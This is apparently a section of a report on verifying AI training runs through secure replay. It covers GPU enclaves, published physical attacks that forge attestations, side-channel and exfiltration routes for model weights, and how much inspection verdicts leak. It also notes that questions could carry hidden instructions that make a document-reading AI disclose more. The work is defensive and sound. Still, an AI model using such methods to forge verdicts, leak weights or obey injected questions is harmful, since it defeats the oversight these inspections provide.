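Many commercial processors already have enclaves, also known as trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of the processor whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software running in the enclave. If enclaves worked perfectly, inspectors could accept a verdict from the developer's own computers and wouldn't need to bring any machines. Enclaves make it much harder to steal data through software. But they offer weak protection against someone who can open the machine, and whichever side houses the replay could do that.

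### How a GPU enclave works

NVIDIA introduced enclaves with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200. The GPU needs an Intel or AMD CPU that can create a confidential virtual machine. This is a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the operator's software never receives. The training program runs inside the virtual machine and passes the heavy calculations to the GPU.

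NVIDIA has published little about how the GPU's side works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it by reading patents and intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on each GPU, and apparently only a small security processor on the chip can use it. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The GPU and the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret and use it to derive keys that encrypt the traffic between them. The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU's package because the chip needs the actual numbers to calculate.

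In a process called measured boot, the CPU also hashes each stage of the software it loads into the virtual machine and keeps the result in a register that later software can add to but not rewrite. The chip signs the attestation, which includes this measurement, with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A developer can then release the key that decrypts its model only if the measurement matches the one expected for an approved program. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this check usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down later work.

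### A replay inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for testing a secret model with a secret set of questions. A replay of one training segment could work in much the same way:

1. The developer and the inspector agree on a replay program, and each builds it from source code to find the measurement that the hardware should report.
2. The machine starts the program in an enclave, where it generates a public key and a matching private key that never leaves.
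3. The chip signs an attestation that covers the measurement, the public key and a random number the inspector has just chosen. The random number prevents the developer from presenting an old attestation.
4. Both sides check the attestation. The developer encrypts the checkpoints, batches and training code with a secret key, then encrypts that key with the enclave's public key, so that only this enclave can unlock the files.
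5. The program decrypts the files and checks them against the hashes that the inspector received during training.
6. It re-runs the segment and tests whether the result is within the agreed tolerance ε of the declared checkpoint.
7. It outputs "pass" or "fail", and the chip signs this verdict together with the hashes of the program and all the files.

The inspector must be able to read the replay program, but not necessarily the developer's training code. Schnabl and colleagues run secret code in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can't interfere with the program that reports the result. Someone or something would still have to check that the training code follows the rules.

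The measurement must cover everything that could change the verdict. If ε were in a settings file that the chip didn't measure, a developer could raise ε and get a genuine "pass" for a forged segment. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for an enclave-based system to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasized them when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service.

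WhatsApp, Apple and Google use enclaves to convince customers that nobody at the company can read their AI requests. Gloria Z argues that inspectors could therefore build on technology that companies already have a commercial reason to maintain.

### Which chips support it, and what it costs

A large model needs many GPUs, but early GPU enclaves could hold only one. On Hopper, NVIDIA later added a mode that protects eight GPUs together but doesn't encrypt the links between them, to improve performance. Enclaves on the Blackwell generation became generally available for single B200 GPUs in August 2025, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Servers with eight B200s or B300s can now encrypt the links between GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the next generation, Rubin, as supported.

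The best public figures for training come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for a company that specializes in confidential computing, but their method was careful, because they ran each job twice on the same server with eight B200s and changed only whether the enclave was on.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
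| Using a model, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Using a model on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | About 10–13% |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

NVIDIA's own tests of a model in use, on B300s, found losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent.

Training slows down more because the GPUs have to exchange large amounts of data at every step and encrypt all of it. The calculations barely slow down. The slowdown is larger when training with 8-bit numbers because the calculations finish faster, so communication takes up a larger share of each step.

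These overheads are much lower than earlier research suggested. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Sending the data in fewer, larger bundles reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to about three times. NVIDIA had not yet released suitable drivers, so Lee and colleagues imitated the enclave's encryption with their own GPU programs. Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for this encryption.

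A 13 percent slowdown would hardly matter for a replay. A 20-hour replay would take about 22.5 hours, and the original training could still run at full speed outside the enclave.

Memory is a bigger problem. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 TB of usable memory, enough to hold the full training state of a model with roughly 100 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights and 14 TB of training state would need at least ten such servers. Asad and Grunseid report that switching on the enclave blocks the usual fast, direct transfer of data between GPUs in different servers. The data must instead pass through both servers' CPUs, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU. They did not measure training across servers, so it is unknown how much this would slow the replay of a frontier model. Giving each server a different group of layers would reduce the traffic.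 A newer standard for connecting devices to enclaves should eventually let the data bypass the CPUs, but it needs support from the CPU, GPU and network card.

An enclave could also make exact replay harder. NVIDIA's enclave mode blocks a feature that some kernels use to combine results from several GPUs, so those kernels must use another method. It also disables the precise timers that some software uses to choose the fastest kernel. Either change could alter the order of additions, so an honest training run done outside the enclave might not match its replay inside to the last bit. A developer could prevent this by choosing kernels before training that work the same way inside and outside the enclave.

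### Replay experiments so far

The closest experiment to a replay inspection is AFTUNE, a system that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. It is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune its secret model on their data. The customers want to know that the provider did the agreed training, and the provider doesn't want to show them the weights.

AFTUNE uses CPU enclaves with 16 GB of memory, too little to train the larger models in the experiment. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the training into a grid of blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. A typical block for Llama-3.1-8B covers four of the model's 32 layers for eight steps.

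During training, the provider saves and hashes the numbers that cross each block's edges. These include the activations, which are the values that one layer passes forward to the next, and the gradients that come back the other way. The provider also saves the weights and optimizer state at intervals. The customer later picks some blocks, and the enclave checks each one:

1. It loads the block's weights, optimizer state and edge values, and checks their hashes.
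2. It runs the layers forward and compares the output x̂ with the recorded output x. The block fails if ‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ is greater than a tolerance τ.
3. It runs the layers backward and compares the gradients in the same way.
4. It updates the weights and compares them with the recorded ones.

Each block shares its edges with its neighbors, so the checks form a chain back to the original model and the customer's data.

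Recording added 11 to 36 percent to the training time of the two language models tested, which have 8 and 14 billion weights, and checking a block took 21 to 122 seconds. Most of the tests used a simple optimizer that needs less memory than Adam. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, the added training time for Llama rose from 21 to 33 percent in one setup, and the time to check a block rose from 48 to 83 seconds.

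Jin and colleagues also looked for attacks small enough to fall within the tolerance. Planting a backdoor by altering the weights required changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in training. But when they checked a finished model's answers using 16-bit numbers, some attacks were no larger than the rounding errors, so they recommend using at least 32-bit numbers for this check.

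Random checks worked well against widespread cheating. If a provider skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5 percent of the blocks would catch it about 87 percent of the time. But if it altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of the four-layer blocks would find the change only half the time.

Block-by-block checking helps preserve secrecy, because someone who broke into the enclave during one check of Llama would get only an eighth of its layers. They might collect the rest from other checks, but those layers would come from different points in training.

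Saving all the activations and gradients from a full training run would be expensive. They take up roughly 50 MB per training example for Llama-3.1-8B, so a run with as many documents as OPEN-1B's, about 300 million, would need around 15 petabytes. The developer could save only some of them and recompute the rest on request, but the recomputed values would have to be bit-for-bit identical to the originals for their hashes to match.

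Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of their own protocol, also on CPU enclaves. It ran three standard tests on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of the difference came from using a CPU, so the Blackwell measurements are a better guide to what a GPU enclave would cost today.

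*PAL*M* (2026) describes a system that attests to properties of AI models. It uses an H100, which is closer to the hardware that a replay would need. But none of these three projects replayed training in a GPU enclave. Jin and colleagues leave attacks on the enclave out of scope, and *PAL*M* excludes physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, but within a few months researchers showed that it often fails to stop them.

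### Cheap attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer, a small device placed between a server's memory modules and the rest of the machine. They built the device for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

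Researchers extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server and could then sign false attestations for software running outside any enclave. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD server, even though AMD had added a feature to block similar attacks made through software.

The attackers forged the CPU's part of the attestation and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. This passed the checks while their AI software ran unprotected, so they did not need to break the GPU's own protection. A developer with this ability could sign a "pass" for a replay that never took place.

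TEE.fail was one of several such attacks:

| Attack | What it broke | Physical access and cost | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD enclaves | Brief access to a memory module; about $10 | AMD updated its firmware |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD enclaves with older DDR4 memory | Interposer; about $50 | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel attestation keys on servers with DDR4 memory | Interposer; under $1,000 | Physical attacks are out of scope |
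| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD enclaves with current DDR5 memory, and systems that rely on them to protect NVIDIA GPUs | Interposer; under $1,000 | Physical attacks are out of scope |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way these CPUs encrypt memory. Encrypting the same data at the same address always produces the same result, so an observer can look for patterns. Intel chose this kind of encryption so that enclaves could use far more memory, and has indicated that a software update can't change it. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

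AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. This is reasonable for its usual customers, but it leaves inspectors without the protection they would need most.

Some attacks don't need physical access. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites 2026 research that used only software to extract the secret from which an older AMD server chip derives its attestation keys. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws, but the inspector has to know which versions are still safe.

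### When the attacker owns the building

Chip makers design server enclaves for data centers whose owners keep intruders out. A bank that rents a cloud server may not trust every administrator with its data, but it can reasonably expect the cloud company's guards to stop someone from soldering parts onto the machine. During an inspection, however, the building's owner may want to attack the machine. Gloria Z considers extracting an enclave's keys through a physical attack fairly easy for a state under an international treaty.

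If the replay happens in the developer's building, breaking the enclave lets the developer fake a verdict, but it gains no secrets because the files are its own. If the replay happens in the inspector's building, the inspector can break the enclave and steal the weights. Moving the machine changes which side has to rely on the enclave, but it is always the side with less control over the hardware.

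A state could also try to read the GPU's memory, where the weights are unencrypted. Gu and colleagues note that this would require opening the chip's package, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model, but a state with thousands of GPUs could spare many to practice on.

### Whose keys sign the verdict?

Even a physically secure enclave depends on its manufacturer. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's secret key, or the power to certify new keys, could produce a valid attestation for any program without having the chip. For most AI servers, that power belongs to Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all headquartered in the United States.

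If China inspected an American developer, it would have to consider whether the US government could make one of these companies certify a false key, which would let the developer sign a "pass" without running the replay. If the United States inspected a Chinese developer, China might fear that the developer would release its weights to an unprotected machine because of a false attestation. It might also fear hidden functions in the chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied that the chips had any.

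The company would struggle to prove such a denial, because outsiders can see so little of the design. Gu and colleagues could not even be sure which of two processors on the GPU produces the attestation. NVIDIA gives different answers in its talks and patents.

The two sides could run the replay on enclaves from several manufacturers, preferably in different countries, and accept a result only if it is the same on all of them. Schnabl and colleagues warn that this makes false results less likely but leaks more likely, because any one broken enclave can expose the secrets. If each of three enclaves had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one failing, which is enough for a leak, would be 27 percent. The replay room with three clusters has the same weakness, so it depends on controlling everything that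 leaves each machine.

### Enclaves inside a guarded room

Enclaves are more useful in a room that both sides guard. An attacker would need time alone with a machine to install an interposer, and cameras and guards could prevent that. The interposer is also a separate object, so technicians from both sides could look for it when they install the memory, which would be much easier than finding a trojan inside a chip. A state might still build an interposer into a normal-looking memory module, so random selection and teardowns would be worthwhile for the modules too.

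Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept attestations only from specific CPUs they know are in secure places. The two sides could list the identity of every CPU and GPU in the replay room and reject attestations from any other chip. This would prevent anyone from borrowing an attestation from another computer, but not from forging one with a key extracted from a listed chip before it arrived. Choosing the chips at random would make such forgery harder.

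The checks would have to work without an internet connection. NVIDIA runs an online service that verifies attestations, but it also offers software that does this locally. Someone would need to bring in updated lists of unsafe keys and firmware, and could send them through the same one-way link as the inspector's other requests.

In such a room, an enclave would mainly protect against people who got past some of the other defenses. A hacker who took over the server's main operating system couldn't easily read the weights, and a technician with a few unsupervised minutes would have trouble copying them. These are real benefits in return for a slowdown of perhaps 13 percent, but the room should be designed so that neither the protection of secrets nor the inspectors' verdict depends on the enclave alone.

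### Openly designed security chips

Openly designed chips could eventually reduce the need to trust one manufacturer. Gloria Z lists OpenTitan and Caliptra, open designs for the part of a chip that stores keys and checks software at startup, and Tropic Square, which makes security chips with open designs. Some Chromebooks already contain open security hardware. Experts from both states could study such a design and test whether it works as intended.

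The two sides would still have to confirm that the factory had built the chip according to the design, which should be easier for a small security chip than for a GPU. They could also require signatures from several chips, each with keys from a different party. Another option is to derive each chip's key from tiny physical variations from manufacturing, so no company has to create the key and put it into the chip.

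An openly designed security chip would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the weakness was in the CPU's memory encryption. The GPU that handled the weights would also still have a closed design. Such a chip might be more useful as the simple device that checks files and compares results in a replay room.

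## How much could leak through side channels?

The optical links of a sealed replay room control the messages that its machines are supposed to send. But computers also give off radio waves, heat and sound, and their power draw varies with the work they do. Information can leak through these side channels if an eavesdropper records the signals from an unmodified machine, or if someone tampers with a machine so that it transmits data through them. In published experiments, signals from unmodified machines have revealed the structure of small models but very few weights. A machine that has been tampered with could leak far more, and the inspector could tamper with the machines it supplies to the room.

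### The limit on any channel

The Shannon-Hartley theorem, a result from the 1940s, gives the fastest rate at which a channel can reliably carry information:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the width in hertz of the frequency band the signal can use, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. Adding noise slows a leak but never completely stops it. For example, if a signal can use a 10,000-hertz band on a power cable, the cable can carry at most 10,000 bits per second when the signal is as strong as the noise, about 66,600 when the signal is 100 times stronger, and about 144 when it is 100 times weaker.

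The theorem is useful to a defender because it holds however clever the thief is. Real equipment always does somewhat worse than the limit.

The time a secret takes to leak is its size divided by the channel's data rate. At one kilobit per second, a trillion eight-bit weights, or eight trillion bits, would take about 250 years to leak, while a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would take 80 seconds.

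| Secret | 1 bit/s | 1 kilobit/s | 100 kilobits/s | 10 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key, 256 bits | 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds | Instant | Instant |
| Description of a method, 10 KB | 22 hours | 80 seconds | 0.8 seconds | Instant |
| Training code, 1 MB | 3 months | 2 hours | 80 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Tokens for 100 steps, 4 GB | 1,000 years | 1 year | 4 days | 53 minutes |
| A trillion 8-bit weights, 1 TB | 250,000 years | 250 years | 2.5 years | 9 days |

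Even if a thief could compress the weights a hundredfold, leaking them at one kilobit per second would still take two and a half years.

The encryption key may be the most dangerous item in the table. If the inspector's government had already copied an encrypted checkpoint, leaking the 256-bit key would let it decrypt the whole model. This is a good reason for Cankaya's rule that confidential files should not leave the developer's site even in encrypted form.

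### What ordinary GPUs give away

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, much as Kimpson did, and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their software classified the chip's work from a single recording as training a model, running one or something other than AI, with 97 percent accuracy. Training was recognizable mainly because the chip's power draw dips briefly when the optimizer updates the weights.

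Gargiulo and Kulp want inspectors to use this signal to catch undeclared training. But an eavesdropper could also use it to learn the time per step, one of the figures that the screens at a replay visit would leave out. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four software changes to hide the signal by making training look like ordinary use of a model. These slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and an improved detector with one extra rule still caught at least 98 percent of the training disguised by each method.

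Unlike the power-cable attack, some attacks don't need a probe. *Energon* (2025) describes how an ordinary user's program can read a GPU's power and temperature and work out details of the model's layers. A replay facility can prevent this fairly easily by keeping those readings inside the room.

Radio signals are harder to contain. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded the radio emissions of five types of consumer GPU as they ran neural networks. From these recordings, they identified layer types with 97.6 percent accuracy and settings such as layer size with 94.0 percent accuracy. On one of the GPUs, accuracy was still 87 percent for layer types and 82 percent for settings from five meters away, with the antenna hidden in a backpack. A concrete wall made little difference, but at seven meters the accuracy for layer types fell to 42 percent.

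Each test used a single GPU running a fairly small model, whereas a replay would use hundreds of GPUs whose signals would overlap. The method also performs poorly on types of layer that were not in its training examples, and an architecture worth stealing might well include some.

Weights are much harder to extract. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called BarraCUDA that needed about 15 million recordings over ten days, with a probe close to the chip on a small NVIDIA board. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Kraken*, recovering all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny network with a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer.

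Horvath and colleagues also detected the influence of a language model's weights in radio signals from a consumer GPU one meter away, behind glass. With two million recordings, they could narrow down the value of the eighth weight in a matrix, assuming the attacker already knew the first seven. They say that exploiting this leak is "not yet practical" and that metal shielding would stop it.

Stealing weights by eavesdropping would be even harder during a replay, because these attacks require the attacker to know the model's inputs, and the batches in a replay are secret. The attacks also combine many recordings of the same weights, but training keeps changing them. In a well-shielded room, accidental signals would probably pose some risk to the architecture and very little to the weights.

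### What a sabotaged machine could send

A sabotaged machine could transmit a chosen secret directly, so nobody would have to reconstruct it from faint traces. In May 2026, MIRI published a survey by Cankaya of the physical channels that could carry data out of monitored AI hardware. This three-week desk study addresses the opposite problem, in which a developer tries to smuggle out the results of secret AI work, but the physical limits are the same whoever sends the data.

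| Channel | Measured in experiments | Estimated in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | 300 kilobits/s at close range; 100 kilobits/s through 15 cm of concrete | |
| Power cables | 1 kilobit/s using software alone | At least several megabits/s with added hardware |
| Sound in air | 800 kilobits/s at 0.7 m; 180 kilobits/s at 6 m | |
| Sound in solid metal | 17 megabits/s through 6 cm of steel | |
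| Sound in cooling water | 4 megabits/s across layers of steel and water | Far above hundreds of bits/s along a pipe |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | | Hundreds of kilobits/s |
| Vibrations picked up by optical fiber | | Megabits/s |
| Magnetic fields | 40 bits/s at 1.5 m through a metal cage | |

The measured rates come from separate experiments, often with purpose-built equipment and over short distances. They don't show what a device hidden inside a server could achieve. But the radio and power-cable experiments used ordinary computer hardware, so an attacker might need only malicious software, which is easier to hide than a transmitter.

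People can carry data out much faster than any of these channels can leak it. Someone who takes ten minutes to walk out with a full 2 TB drive moves data at about 27 gigabits per second. Searches at the door therefore matter more for protecting weights than radio shielding does.

### Shielding, filtering, jamming and listening

Shielding and filters weaken the signal, while jamming adds noise. Listening for suspicious transmissions also helps, because it forces a sender to keep the signal weak enough to escape notice. The survey combines these defenses in one formula:

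C ≤ B log₂(1 + aP/J)

P is the power of the strongest signal a sender can risk, a is the fraction of that power that gets through the shielding and filters, and J is the power of the jamming noise. To limit a radio channel one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the defenses would have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

This should be possible for radio. In tests, some enclosures designed to a US National Security Agency specification weakened radio signals by a factor of 10 billion. AI racks are harder to enclose because they need thick power cables, cooling and a strong flow of air. Cankaya therefore suggests a cheaper metal enclosure around each group of racks, with bends in the openings and a jammer inside.

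The jammer could also drown out the signals that the defender's own sensors are meant to detect. The defender can solve this by switching the jammer off for brief moments or by subtracting the known noise from the sensor readings. The survey cites a demonstration with ordinary radios that reduced the noise by a factor of about 8,000.

Power cables are harder to filter because the filter has to let the electricity through, and commercial filters typically also pass frequencies in the thousands of hertz. Cankaya calculates that the 64 cables feeding a group of eight racks could together leak between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second at those frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of their signals below 20,000 hertz, so a filter might let some of those through too. Cankaya estimates that added noise could reduce the leak to tens of bits per second per cable. At 20 bits per second each,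 the 64 cables would still leak about 1.3 kilobits per second in total.

Sound is easier to block. Vibration-absorbing mounts and gaps between racks interrupt its path through solids, and letting the cooling water fall through air interrupts its path through the water. For optical fiber, the defender can convert signals to electricity and resend them, as the developer's hardware already does in the replay room.

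With all these measures, Cankaya expects a guarded data center to limit the total leak to a few kilobits per second. The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. This estimate excludes the guards and any hardware that inspectors destroy while searching for hidden devices. Taking apart ten racks could cost tens of millions of dollars.

These are estimates for a design that still needs a prototype and hostile testing. The cost of the power filters is especially uncertain, because manufacturers mostly make them to order and by hand.

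### Timing and traffic patterns

Even a cable that carries only permitted data can leak information through the timing and size of the messages. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* quotes a theoretical maximum of 81,913 bits per second for leaks through timing on a one-gigabit link, or one bit per packet. At that rate, a sender could transmit a 10-kilobyte description of a method in about a second.

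The developer can remove most of this leakage from the replay room's outgoing link by controlling when messages leave. Traffic between the servers in a cluster is much heavier and harder to regulate. Encryption hides its contents, but an observer could still see bursts of traffic at each training step.

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to hide such patterns by giving each server a separate network device that sends encrypted packets of one size at fixed intervals. When the server has nothing to send, the device sends dummy data, so someone watching the cable sees the same traffic whether the server is busy or idle.

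A malicious program could also try to signal by slowing the server's permitted traffic. To test this, Lee and colleagues overloaded a server's memory and measured the effect on network delays. On an ordinary connection, the average delay rose by 44 percent, which an outsider could easily detect. When the network device used its own memory, as it does in IOValve, the delay rose by less than 1 percent.

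In a test of simple data transfers, IOValve reduced network throughput by 17 to 39 percent, but fine-tuning two Llama 3 models took only 2.1 to 4.1 percent longer. Fine-tuning slowed less because the GPUs spent most of their time calculating. The experiment used only two servers, each with one old GPU. A replay cluster with hundreds of fast GPUs would spend a larger share of its time communicating, so it would probably slow down more. Hiding the traffic would still justify a somewhat slower replay.

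Lee and colleagues assume that the data center's owner prevents physical attacks. IOValve does nothing about radio or power signals, so it would complement the shielded enclosure.

### A stricter limit for the replay room

A leak of a few kilobits per second may be acceptable for the problem Cankaya's survey addresses, because at five kilobits per second, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years to move. But in the replay room, Cankaya warns, even a few bits could matter. Over a 20-hour replay, a leak of one kilobit per second would carry 9 MB, which could include much of the training code.

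To keep the total leak below 10 kilobytes, the room's side channels would have to be limited to a combined rate of about one bit per second. Even that might be too much, because a single bit could reveal, for example, whether the developer used a particular method. Limiting a radio channel one gigahertz wide to one bit per second requires a signal about 1.4 billion times weaker than the noise.

The stricter limit also makes some slow channels important. The survey sets magnetic fields aside because they carry so little data, but a channel of 40 bits per second could send a 10-kilobyte description in 33 minutes. Low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through metal that stops radio waves, so the developer might have to rely on distance rather than metal shielding.

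The threat of detection is also less useful against an inspector who steals a method, because the inspector needs to succeed only once and the developer can't undo the theft. A developer that smuggles out results has to keep doing so, which gives inspectors many chances to catch it.

Owning the building gives the developer one advantage over the defender in the survey. A sabotaged machine's signal has to reach a receiver, which the inspector would have to smuggle in or place outside the fence. The inspector's other sensors could conceal a receiver, as UNSCOM's camera system did in Iraq, so the developer should keep them well away from the replay room.

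The room's small size also makes expensive defenses affordable. If the developer spent ten times the survey's highest estimate per rack, protecting three racks would cost about $560,000. The developer could also guard the area around the room out to a distance beyond the range of the radio attacks that Xiao and colleagues demonstrated. It might run the racks from batteries inside the shielding, so no power cable crossed the boundary during the replay. Three racks drawing 130 kilowatts each would use about 8 megawatt-hours in 20 hours, which would probably require at least two container-sized batteries.

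The developer would still have to remove nearly 400 kilowatts of heat, and the water or air that carried it out could also carry a signal. Replaying a frontier run may well take more than three racks, which would make the batteries and cooling harder to provide.

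## What does the verdict itself give away?

Even if a replay room leaked nothing through radio, power or cooling, inspectors would still need to receive the results. A "pass" or "fail" on a replayed segment reveals very little beyond whether the developer reported that segment honestly. The risk of exposing secrets grows when inspectors can choose what to ask, or when a failed check entitles them to see more.

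### The limit on what answers can carry

If each report can take r values, n reports can form rⁿ different sequences. Receiving one of those sequences gives the inspector at most

log₂(rⁿ) = n log₂ r

bits of information. A thousand pass-or-fail results therefore carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is about one long sentence of text. The 2 TB of weights in a trillion-weight model would take 16 trillion results. This limit holds for any test, even one that the inspector wrote to steal secrets, as long as nothing but the answers leaves the room.

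A pass/fail verdict usually reveals less than its maximum of one bit. *Quantifying Information Leakage in Finite Order Deterministic Programs* (2010) measures leakage as the information that a program's output gives about its input. For a program without randomness, this equals the output's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. If 99 percent of checks pass, each result reveals about 0.08 bits on average.

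*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies the same limit to a prototype in which an AI model reads private files and answers questions about them. With four possible answers and 40 questions, a session can leak at most 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this is too little to extract model weights or a 256-bit encryption key. The limit does protect weights, but an inspector who could ask for one bit of a key per question would have the whole key after seven sessions. A limit on questions therefore has to apply to the total across all visits and all inspectors who might share notes.

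### Finding a hidden number

Suppose an inspector knows that a learning rate lies between 0 and 0.001, and may ask whether it exceeds any number. OPEN-1B's peak rate was 0.00045, so the questions might go like this:

| Is the rate above... | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005? | No | 0 to 0.0005 |
| 0.00025? | Yes | 0.00025 to 0.0005 |
| 0.000375? | Yes | 0.000375 to 0.0005 |
| 0.0004375? | Yes | 0.0004375 to 0.0005 |
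| 0.00046875? | No | 0.0004375 to 0.00046875 |

Each yes-or-no answer halves the range of possible values, so twenty answers narrow it to about a millionth of its original size (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The method works for any quantity that a test can compare with a threshold, such as the share of code in the training data.

To locate a learning rate precisely with 20 threshold questions, the inspector has to choose each question after seeing the last answer. If the inspector had to list 20 evenly spaced thresholds in advance, the answers would locate the rate only to within about a twentieth of the range. But the inspector could ask whether each of the rate's first 20 binary digits is a 1, and those questions work just as well when written in advance. A developer who reviewed them should object, since no sensible rule depends on the tenth binary digit of a learning rate.

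Fixing the questions in advance also only slows the inspector down. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) shows that with no limit on the number of questions, a fixed list can extract as much information as questions chosen in response to earlier answers.

### Checking the replay and checking the rules

In Shavit's protocol, the inspector first confirms that the transcript is genuine, and can then compute anything about it that bears on the rules. An honest developer can expect to pass the first step, so the inspector learns almost nothing new from the result. The second step can reveal much more. For example, one of Shavit's sample rules would cap the scores on chosen tests of models trained beyond a set amount with reinforcement learning on writing code. Checking this rule involves the developer's methods, its use of computing power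 and the model's abilities, all of which would interest a rival.

The answers need not reveal much if the agreement fixes the thresholds. If the highest permitted score is 60 out of 100, every compliant developer passes, and the inspector learns only that the score is no higher than 60. But if the inspector can change the threshold, they can find the exact score with seven questions. A rival state could then learn how good an unreleased model is at hacking. The safest tests are therefore those every compliant developer would pass.

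Such tests are hard to write for every rule because, as Baker and colleagues point out, fixed tests require a lot of foresight. Human auditors could design new tests as they went along, but they would have to see intermediate results. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of physically isolating auditors who volunteer for it. Isolation would limit what the auditors could pass on during the inspection, but afterward they could still remember what they had seen.

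### Asking about a particular document

Membership inference means working out whether a developer trained on a particular document. A compliance test could make this easy. Suppose an agreement bans certain dangerous texts, and the inspector supplies their hashes so that the facility can look for matches. The developer can't tell from a hash whether the text describes a virus or is a rival company's internal report. If the list contains only one document, a "fail" shows that the developer used it. If the developer used one of 1,000 documents, the inspector could identify it in about ten tests by checking half of the remaining documents each time. The result might expose a confidential licensing deal or the use of stolen material.

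A test that covers only the replayed segments would often miss the document. Twenty-two of OPEN-1B's 810 segments, for example, contain less than 3 percent of the data. A test on the finished model could cover the whole run, because models tend to predict text better if they trained on it. The inspector could hide the document in a set of test questions and ask whether the model's error was below a threshold. Choi and colleagues use a similar effect to detect forged transcripts. The effect is probably weak for a document that a large model saw once, but stronger for fine-tuning data or documents that appeared many times.

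The developer could insist on seeing the documents behind the hashes. That would work for ordinary texts, but the inspector may not want to hand over a collection of weapons instructions. If both sides trusted a third party, it could check the list instead.

### Distances, error messages and timing

In Shavit's scheme, the developer may also have to disclose the distances between checkpoints so that the inspector can decide which segments to check. At 32 bits each, the distances for 810 segments would take up about 3.2 kilobytes, and they could reveal how the learning rate changed during the run. Shavit suggests a cryptographic proof that the distances are correct, which would keep the checkpoints secret but still show the inspector the distances. The facility could instead report each distance as one of four sizes, which would take about 200 bytes in total. Or the facility could choose the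 segments itself and report no distances.

Ordinary error messages could also reveal secrets. A message about a failed matrix multiplication might give the dimensions of the model's layers, and a crash report might include lines of code. The facility should replace these messages with a short list of agreed codes. The filter in Rowstron's prototype blocks everything except four permitted answers. Without the filter, an inspector could hide instructions in a question to make the AI reveal more.

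A few extra codes may be worth the extra information they leak. The facility could report which of Cankaya's three kinds of failure had occurred: a bad file, a wrong result or a disagreement between clusters. With "pass", that makes four outcomes, or two bits per report instead of one. The extra bit could show that a machine was probably at fault and spare the developer a much more revealing investigation.

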